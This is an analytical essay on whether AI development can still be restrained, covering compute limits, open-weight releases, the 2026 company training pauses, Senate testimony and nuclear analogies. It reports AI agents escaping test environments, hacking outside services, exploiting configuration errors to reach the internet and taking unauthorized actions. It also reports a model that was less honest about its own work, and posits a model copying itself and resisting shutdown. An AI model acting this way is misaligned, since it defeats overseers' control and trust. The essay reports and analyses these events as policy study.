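Suppose training a dangerous model today would take 10,000 GPUs and a thousand times as much computation as the law allows. The table shows how long the limit would keep such a model out of reach, and how many GPUs would be enough to train it two years from now in a run of the same length on the same kind of chip.

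| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the limit no longer prevents it | GPUs needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | About 1,100 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | About 280 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | About 3 |

The estimates probably differ so much because researchers measure different things. Some measure how well a model predicts text, and others how well it does on tests of mathematics or programming, where a new training technique can raise scores quickly. Researchers also differ in what computation they count. A small model trained on the answers of a large one can reach a given score with little computation, but only because someone has already trained the large one. Counting only the small model's computation makes progress look very fast. Some improvements also help large models more than small ones, so the estimate depends on which models a researcher compares. Developers seldom retrain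 old models with new methods to isolate the effect of those methods. A rate measured over a few months after a breakthrough also may not last for years.

Governments could lower the limit as methods improved. To keep the same margin, they would have to cut it each year to a third of its previous level at the slowest rate of improvement, and to less than 2% at the fastest. Each cut would subject more small clusters, and more of their lawful users, to inspection. Barnett thinks limits on computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU became enough to train a dangerous model.

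Faster chips would add to the problem, because fewer of them could supply the same amount of computation. If chips doubled in speed every two years, even at the 3-fold rate the number a model needs would fall a thousandfold in 4.8 years instead of 6.3.

Restricting research would have the opposite effect. If governments could hold the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, a thousandfold drop would take 17 years. Barnett thinks some such restrictions would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. They would be hard to enforce, because a government can hide a research programme more easily than a data centre.

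A developer could also evade the limit by training one model across many small clusters, each too small to be monitored. Governments might respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic between them, though a competent developer might disguise the traffic.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make restraint much harder or effectively impossible. He rates five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible.

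| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Methods of defeating chip monitoring |
| Compute threshold | Continued progress in algorithms; new approaches that need far less computation or gain from longer running | Training across scattered clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
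| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate by itself | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

All five developments that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or files that people, or the model itself, can copy. A model operating on its own might obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse or shutting down the internet, and warns that even these might fail. Political leaders, by contrast, can change their minds, for example by admitting inspectors they refused the year before.

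Methods for training across scattered clusters have also been published, and nobody could recall them. Barnett presumably rates this pathway only "difficult" because governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters. His ratings therefore describe how hard it would be to restore effective control, which may be possible even after a disclosure.

Several pathways make others worse. More efficient algorithms matter more if many chips are untracked, because there is more hidden hardware to run them on. A war between the United States and China would make inspections almost impossible to negotiate and give both countries a stronger motive to build more capable AI.

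These ratings are one author's judgements, from an institute that wants governments to restrain AI. He gives reasons for them but does not measure difficulty or estimate probabilities. The number of pathways does not show how likely governments are to lose control, because the pathways overlap. For example, someone must train a dangerous model before anyone can release it. The points about copying and chip numbers do not depend on his views about restraint, but the urgency of his argument relies on a more disputed premise, that developers may soon train a catastrophically dangerous model.

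Barnett does not identify a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, exactly what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open. He recommends that they track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. He also wants companies to report their models' capabilities, and the United States and China to begin exchanging information. He describes the cost of these measures as relatively small, though their benefit is uncertain if nobody can say when it would be too late.

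### Open-weight models

The clearest example of disclosure in AI is the release of an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot recall them. If a developer shared the weights with only a few partners, the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but they could not easily verify that nobody had made another copy.

Governments could still limit what people do with a released model. They could forbid cloud companies to host it, which would stop most businesses from using it, but not people who own a few suitable chips. The developer could decline to publish a successor, and the released model would gradually fall behind. Anyone who wanted to build something much more capable from it might still need a large computing cluster. Governments can also make the later steps in a crime harder. Someone who uses a model to help make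 a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Holding back a closed model does less to limit a capability if an open one will soon have it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced capabilities and those available to the public at "at most a few months". They count paid access to closed models as public availability, along with open weights, but they also say that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. His estimate doesn't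 measure the gap between open and closed models, since a Chinese model may be either.

If open models are six months behind the leading models, a company that withholds a dangerous capability gives others about six months to prepare, or longer if developers of open models hold back too. The gap might widen if the leading companies stopped, because their rivals learn from them what is possible and can sometimes train on their models' answers.

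Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting open models would sacrifice their benefits. Outside researchers can study the risks of open models directly, defenders can use the models, and competition keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. If many products rely on the same closed model, a flaw in it affects them all, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They accept that open releases could make it harder to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, if one ever existed. They advise governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course. A government that changed course could stop later releases, but it could not recall the models already published.

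### What AI companies stopped in 2026

Company decisions in 2026 are direct evidence of how easily developers can interrupt their own commitments. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly.

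OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, developers reward a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company reported great costs and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computation it checks.

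A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. By then it had blocked internet access and set AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

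OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests found that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set and less reliable in describing what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company kept refining the underlying model. On 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation became public, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). The cancellation kept one version from customers and delayed the next improvement by weeks, but OpenAI still had the weights and could continue development.

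Anthropic had similar trouble with agents that accessed external systems during tests. It suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks by its own account. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed. In its October stock market filing, Anthropic disclosed a further delay of more than a month to a new base model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the delay was meant to protect the weights from theft, which could not have been undone.

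On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This may be the model mentioned in the filing. He said no specific incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Ortutay also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic would lose as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in twelve weeks the year before.

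Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it may use a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

These episodes show that a large company can halt training within days, even when it has strong commercial reasons to continue. They are weaker evidence that it could stop for years. Each company acted alone and kept its weights, staff and chips. The pauses with a stated length lasted weeks, while the pause in recombinant DNA research lasted seven months and covered a whole field. Outsiders relied mainly on the companies themselves to learn what had stopped.

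### Products, dependence and data centres

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once, which no publisher of open weights can do. The likely obstacle is opposition from customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained, including some who had grown attached to GPT-4o, and within days the company restored it for paying customers.

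Barnett expects this kind of resistance to grow as businesses, armed forces and individuals rely on AI for more of what they do. He rates this dependence as difficult, but not almost impossible, to reverse. It partly resembles lock-in, since a firm that has reorganised its work around AI would have to retrain or rehire people to go back. His plan would not require this, because existing models would stay in use and only the development of more capable ones would stop. This would disrupt today's users far less than a ban on AI.

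Investors might lose more. Barnett notes that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will continue to improve. If it stopped improving, the buildings and chips could still run existing models, but they might earn less than their owners expected. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and it warned in its filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Its shares nevertheless rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. One day's trading can have many causes, so this shows at most that investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. A permanent limit would threaten much more of the company's value, so its owners would have a stronger reason to oppose it.

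A government could limit investors' losses by refusing to allow new chips and letting those already in use wear out, though this would take longer to work.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Barnett that AI methods spread easily and that controls on computation weaken over time, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. They argue that such policies must become increasingly intrusive to keep working as training becomes cheaper, and that these policies leave society unprepared if they fail, for example because someone leaks a model's weights. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing institutions to prevent harm where they can and to limit it and recover when it happens.

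In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has been shown, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and inspection, and sometimes military force, but governments had a physical material to control, enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck and that rival states can match the leading models within months.

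This is truer of running models than of training them. Advanced chips are scarce, and governments could limit the supply through the few factories that make them, at least for a time. But Barnett's own figures show that limiting chips matters less as algorithms improve, and does little to contain a model once its weights have spread. His answer is to restrict research as well, the kind of escalation Kapoor and Narayanan warn about.

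Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence for resilience comes from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, released repairs faster and paid people who reported flaws. Defenders have also gained a great deal from tools that find flaws far faster than a person can, which have been freely available for years. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a while, that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and that governments have invested too little in resilience.

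The main question is whether society could recover from the worst thing an AI system might do. People can repair a hacked network and learn from the attack, so preparing and adapting works well against that danger, but it offers much less protection against a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the loss of control over AI a speculative risk whose true probability may be zero, but they made that case before the escapes of 2026. Those escapes show that agents can get past the safeguards of companies that are trying to contain them. OpenAI and Anthropic both regained control, however, so the escapes don't show that such an agent could resist a determined effort to shut it down.

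Governments can act before settling this question. Barnett wants companies to report incidents and the law to protect employees who reveal dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor include both among the measures that would help however AI develops.

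## How the two kinds of irreversibility are confused in debates about AI

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025). He was right about published algorithms, which nobody can recall. But it does not follow that nobody can limit the next generation of AI systems, though people often take such remarks to mean this. Some people who want to stop AI make a different mistake, which is to act as though they knew when the loss of control they fear would happen.

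### A study of six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the subcommittee's six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, which included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. She then went through the testimony statement by statement, marking passages of one to six lines, grouping them into themes, and noting what the speakers took for granted about AI.

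She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's uses. The second was that American companies, if lightly regulated, would protect American values against China's. The third was that AI is inevitable.

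The study is a useful record of what people said but weaker evidence of who persuaded whom. Leach does not count how often each belief came up, and she mentions no second coder to check how she sorted the passages. She is also openly critical of the industry, which matters most when a belief is only implied. For example, Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that people have time to adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach acknowledges that he did not call AI inevitable but thinks he assumed it was.

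Her figures for the witnesses are inconsistent. She writes that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but her appendix lists 21 people. It labels eight as industry only, three as industry and something else, and two as formerly industry. The industry's share is therefore 38%, 52% or 62%, depending on who is counted. None of these quite justifies her statement that participants "overwhelmingly represent" the industry.

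### What Dally's testimony supports

Dally gave three reasons for thinking the genie was out of the bottle: algorithms are widely published, software can travel anywhere instantly, and many AI tools and models are open source. All three concern disclosure, and they show that nobody can take back what developers have released.

A published algorithm tells a company how to train a model, but the company can still decide not to use the chips, electricity and money that training requires. In his written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023), Dally defined "frontier" models as future systems far more capable than any then in use. He urged developers not to "unleash" them before they were safe, so he must have thought that developers could still hold them back.

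Dally needed a further premise to argue that governments cannot limit training. He said that no nation or company "controls a 'chokepoint' to AI development", because other countries can build AI with or without American parts. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how anyone could police a dangerous model that is easy to carry around, Dally replied that governments could effectively regulate how people use models but would struggle to regulate their creation, because developers would go elsewhere. This argument is about competition and supply, and it would be just as strong if every algorithm were secret, provided that several countries knew the secrets.

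The chokepoint premise is much more doubtful than the one about algorithms. As written, the premise is only that no single nation controls a chokepoint, so several nations might still control one together. At the hearing, Dally went further and said "there really isn't a chokepoint". But few factories make the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia depends on suppliers in Taiwan. When Senator Josh Hawley asked how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the company's supply, Dally (2023) answered in *Questions for the Record* that Nvidia would need to find other sources for a wide range of components and services, but he did not say how long that would take.

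Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, testified alongside him and thought more control was possible. He called the United States the world leader in AI chips, cloud computing and models, and suggested export controls on all three. He also suggested that companies might have to tell an independent authority when a training run begins and ends. Both men had commercial interests in the question. Export controls could cost Nvidia sales, and under Smith's plan chips would go to trusted, licensed data centres, which Microsoft could run.

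Dally still supported licences for AI services in high-risk fields, and he argued that rules would work only if every major power took part. His two premises support seeking joint limits, since they are reasons to expect one country's limits to fail. Leach quotes the genie passage as an example of industry witnesses arguing that limits on AI's spread are neither possible nor desirable. That describes Dally's remarks about training and chips fairly well, but not his testimony as a whole.

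The same hearing produced a better example of something a company could not take back. Hawley said that Microsoft had released a database of 10 million faces in 2016, without those people's consent, and had taken it down three years later. He believed that China had used it to train facial recognition systems. Smith said he was not familiar with that, and attributed China's lead to the large amount of data it collects itself. Whoever was right, Microsoft could not retrieve the copies by removing the database from its site. But governments can still restrict what people do with such data. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, asked the senators to ban biometric surveillance in public places and to "resist the idea that AI is inevitable".

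### Booker's genie and Blumenthal's gold rush

Senator Cory Booker had already used the same metaphor at the first hearing, in May 2023. Leach quotes him as saying that there was no way to put the genie in the bottle because "Globally, it's exploding". Booker was talking about AI's rapid spread, which makes an agreement harder to reach because more countries and companies have to join it, but does not make one impossible.

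Blumenthal pointed to commercial incentives, telling the second hearing that he did not expect a pause, because companies were in a "gold rush" with no rules. He also called AI "an inexorable flow of development", according to the U.S. Senate transcript. His scepticism about a pause was sound as a forecast for 2023. But legislators can make rules, so his prediction was partly about what he and his colleagues would do.

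Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted a framework that would require licences for companies developing high-risk AI, create an independent oversight body and restrict exports. Leach overlooks this in concluding that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. At Dally's hearing, Blumenthal announced that "there will be regulation" and warned that AI would be even harder to contain than social media "if we let this horse get out of the barn". Minutes later, Dally told him that the genie was already out. Both could be right, because Dally was talking about algorithms that had already been published and Blumenthal about an industry that was still growing.

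Leach also notices that industry witnesses described AI as inevitable and yet so fragile that strict rules would hold it back. These claims can both be true if AI is unstoppable worldwide but easy to drive out of one country, as Dally feared. But then the witnesses were arguing about which country would lead in AI, and the senators still had to decide whether countries could limit it together.

### Mistakes by people who want to stop AI

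In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Anthony Aguirre (2024) warned that humanity may "irreversibly cross a threshold" by creating AI that is better than people at cognitive tasks in general. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He argued that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably loyal, and that even if someone succeeded, rival governments would try to seize or destroy it and competition would push its owners to hand over more and more decisions. If he is right, people would no longer have the power to undo the loss of control, even if every algorithm were secret.

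The danger may be real even if nobody knows where the threshold is. Aguirre wanted to stop near the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which he put at about 10²⁵ operations. In a footnote, he observed that a kilogram of uranium contains about 10²⁴ atoms and that being above or below that number matters a great deal. Physicists can measure how much uranium sustains a chain reaction, but nobody has measured an equivalent for AI. Aguirre accepted this, writing that "we don't really know how far we can let AI advance".

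Companies have since built much more capable models than GPT-4, and in 2026 they could still stop training and running them. This does not prove Aguirre wrong, since he thought the threshold might be one or two generations further on. But it does mean that his limit is better treated as a safety margin than as a known point of no return. He was more cautious about timing in a later statement published by the Future of Life Institute (2026), where he said that people were "approaching a runaway to superintelligence" but gave no date.

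People also mistake a forecast of when a danger will appear for a deadline for preventing it. In July 2023, Blumenthal said that several witnesses expected some of the most severe biological dangers within two years. Their forecast is still hard to check because the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models was inconclusive. Even a correct forecast would not establish the last date on which action could help. If safeguards take three years to build and the danger is two years away, it is already too late to have them ready. But suppliers who can start screening orders for dangerous DNA within a month still have time, and screening would remain useful after the danger arrived.

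Another mistake is to treat a cancelled product, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, as a capability that no longer exists, even though the company still has the weights. A company can also easily change a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo the effects of what the chatbot has already told people. Smith told Hawley that Microsoft had fixed its Bing chatbot the day after it urged a journalist to end his marriage. Hawley answered that this was a repair after the fact, and that he did not want children to be the company's "guinea pig".

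Finally, delaying superintelligence could do more harm than good even if nobody could undo it, though some people reason that its irreversibility justifies any delay. Suppose that a permanent loss of control would do 1,000 units of harm, and that we lose 5 units of benefit for each year without superintelligence. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of losing control by more than half a percentage point. The first year of delay might do that if researchers used it well, whereas the tenth might not. Anyone who treats the harm as infinite can avoid this calculation, but then even the smallest reduction in risk would justify waiting for ever, whatever the evidence about the lost benefits.

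Aguirre does not make this mistake, because he argues that little would be lost by stopping. He thinks existing systems, and narrow ones built for particular tasks, could provide nearly all the benefits people want from AI. Someone waiting for a cure that those systems cannot find would disagree that the loss is small.

### The nuclear comparison

At Dally's hearing, Blumenthal compared AI with nuclear technology. The United States works with some of its adversaries on nuclear safety, he said, but uses export controls to keep certain technologies from them. Dally replied that AI is different because it has no chokepoint. They were disagreeing about materials, but the genie metaphor is about knowledge.

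*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for works in English. She included only those that examined a nuclear case or theory closely and made recommendations for AI, so her selection probably favours researchers who find the comparison useful. The similarities and differences they discuss fall into several groups, which support different conclusions.

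| What people compare | Nuclear weapons | AI | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Spread despite secrecy | Widely published | Whether anyone can recall the knowledge |
| Finished product | A bomb, which nobody can copy | Weights, which anyone holding them can copy | Whether control can survive a leak |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Whether governments can limit production |
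| Detecting the input | Easier, because it is radioactive | Harder | Whether rivals can check compliance |
| View of the danger | Widely shared after Hiroshima | Disputed | Whether governments will agree to limits |

The comparison is closest for ideas. Hatz reports Ord's argument that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas behind a powerful AI system would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. A leading developer should therefore not postpone safety research in the hope of having time for it just before finishing. Ord's argument is a good reason not to rely on secrecy, but it does not rule out governments limiting what the rivals build.

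AI chips are only partly similar to nuclear materials. Sastry and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that governments can control chips somewhat as they control nuclear material, because chips are physical objects with few suppliers. They acknowledge that chips are harder to detect and that nuclear history has no equivalent to the release of a trained model. Controlling all the world's enriched uranium and plutonium would allow a government to prevent anyone from building a bomb, but even if it controlled every new AI chip, people could still run a released model on the chips they already had.

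Opinions differ most about verification. Many of the works Hatz reviewed are pessimistic because software changes quickly and the same system can have civilian and military uses. Baker, who studied how countries verified nuclear treaties, thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulties to a level they have coped with before if they concentrate on chips and develop their methods in advance. Building and testing those methods could settle the disagreement.

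The spread of nuclear knowledge did not alone determine whether governments could agree to control nuclear weapons. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Governments reached an agreement after the knowledge had spread, opening the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, by which time five countries had tested nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping the weapons from others.

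Some proposals based on nuclear strategy assume that countries can stop one another's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a country that tried to dominate others through superintelligence would expect its rivals to attack its AI facilities. This could work only if the project depended on facilities that the rivals could find and disable. Anyone who thinks that public algorithms make AI unstoppable would have to reject this proposal.

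Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can help identify policies that would fail and make ambitious ones easier to discuss. That is reasonable, but the fact that people once took an ambitious policy seriously is not evidence that it would work for AI.

### Proposals to prohibit or slow superintelligence

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable. The statement has no legal force. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reports that more than 50,000 people have signed it, including five Nobel laureates.

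The signatories of this proposal want governments to accept a restriction that they could later lift, to avoid an outcome that they might not be able to reverse. The objection that the genie is out of the bottle does not apply, because the signatories are not asking anyone to recall algorithms or existing models. The Future of Life Institute describes them as favouring controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. The harder problems are deciding what counts as superintelligence, catching those who build it secretly, and judging when scientists agree. If building superintelligence were the only way to learn whether it can be controlled, the conditions for lifting the ban might never be met.

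An outcome can be irreversible without being inevitable. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) fears an outcome that he thinks people can avoid now but could not reverse later.

In July 2026, a group including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed slowing the development of superintelligence instead of banning it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants the world's major powers to make a deal in which the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would continue to make AI more capable, but gradually. Kokotajlo said the companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

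This plan separates disclosure from commitment. Companies would limit how fast they proceed, keep secret the files that would let others run their models, and share the rest. But if they published better training methods, others would need fewer chips to build a dangerous model, and those methods would stay public even if the slowdown collapsed. The companies could reduce this risk by showing some methods only to inspectors, though rivals might then doubt what the inspectors told them.

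### Four questions to ask

When someone claims that a development in AI is irreversible, it helps to ask what exactly would be irreversible, for whom, what reversing it would take, and what the evidence is. For example, Dally also warned at the 2023 hearing that if foreign buyers could not get American chips, they would buy others, perhaps from Singapore. Software engineers would then write their programs for those chips, and leadership in the technology would move there.

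The irreversible change Dally described would be the loss of America's lead in AI chips. That lead is a position in a market, and losing it would be a case of lock-in. Such a loss has nothing to do with whether anyone can recall an algorithm or limit the training of new models.

Nvidia, other American companies and the US government would bear the loss. Buyers elsewhere might hardly notice, and chipmakers in Singapore would gain. The argument is therefore a reason for the United States not to restrict its exports alone, but not a reason against an agreement that also binds the other countries that make chips.

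Regaining the lead would be possible but expensive. Engineers would have to rewrite their software, and the United States might have to pay them to do it, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. According to Dally's written testimony, Nvidia introduced CUDA, its system for programming its chips, in 2006 and won over developers one at a time. By 2023 it had more than four million.

Dally's example of Singapore was hypothetical, so this history is the best evidence he gave. It supports his fear that a lost lead would be hard to win back, but it also suggests that a rival would need years to attract engineers away from Nvidia, which would give the US government time to notice and change its policy. Better evidence would come from customers who had lost access to Nvidia's chips. Researchers could count how many moved their software to another company's chips, and how many moved back once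 they could buy from Nvidia again.
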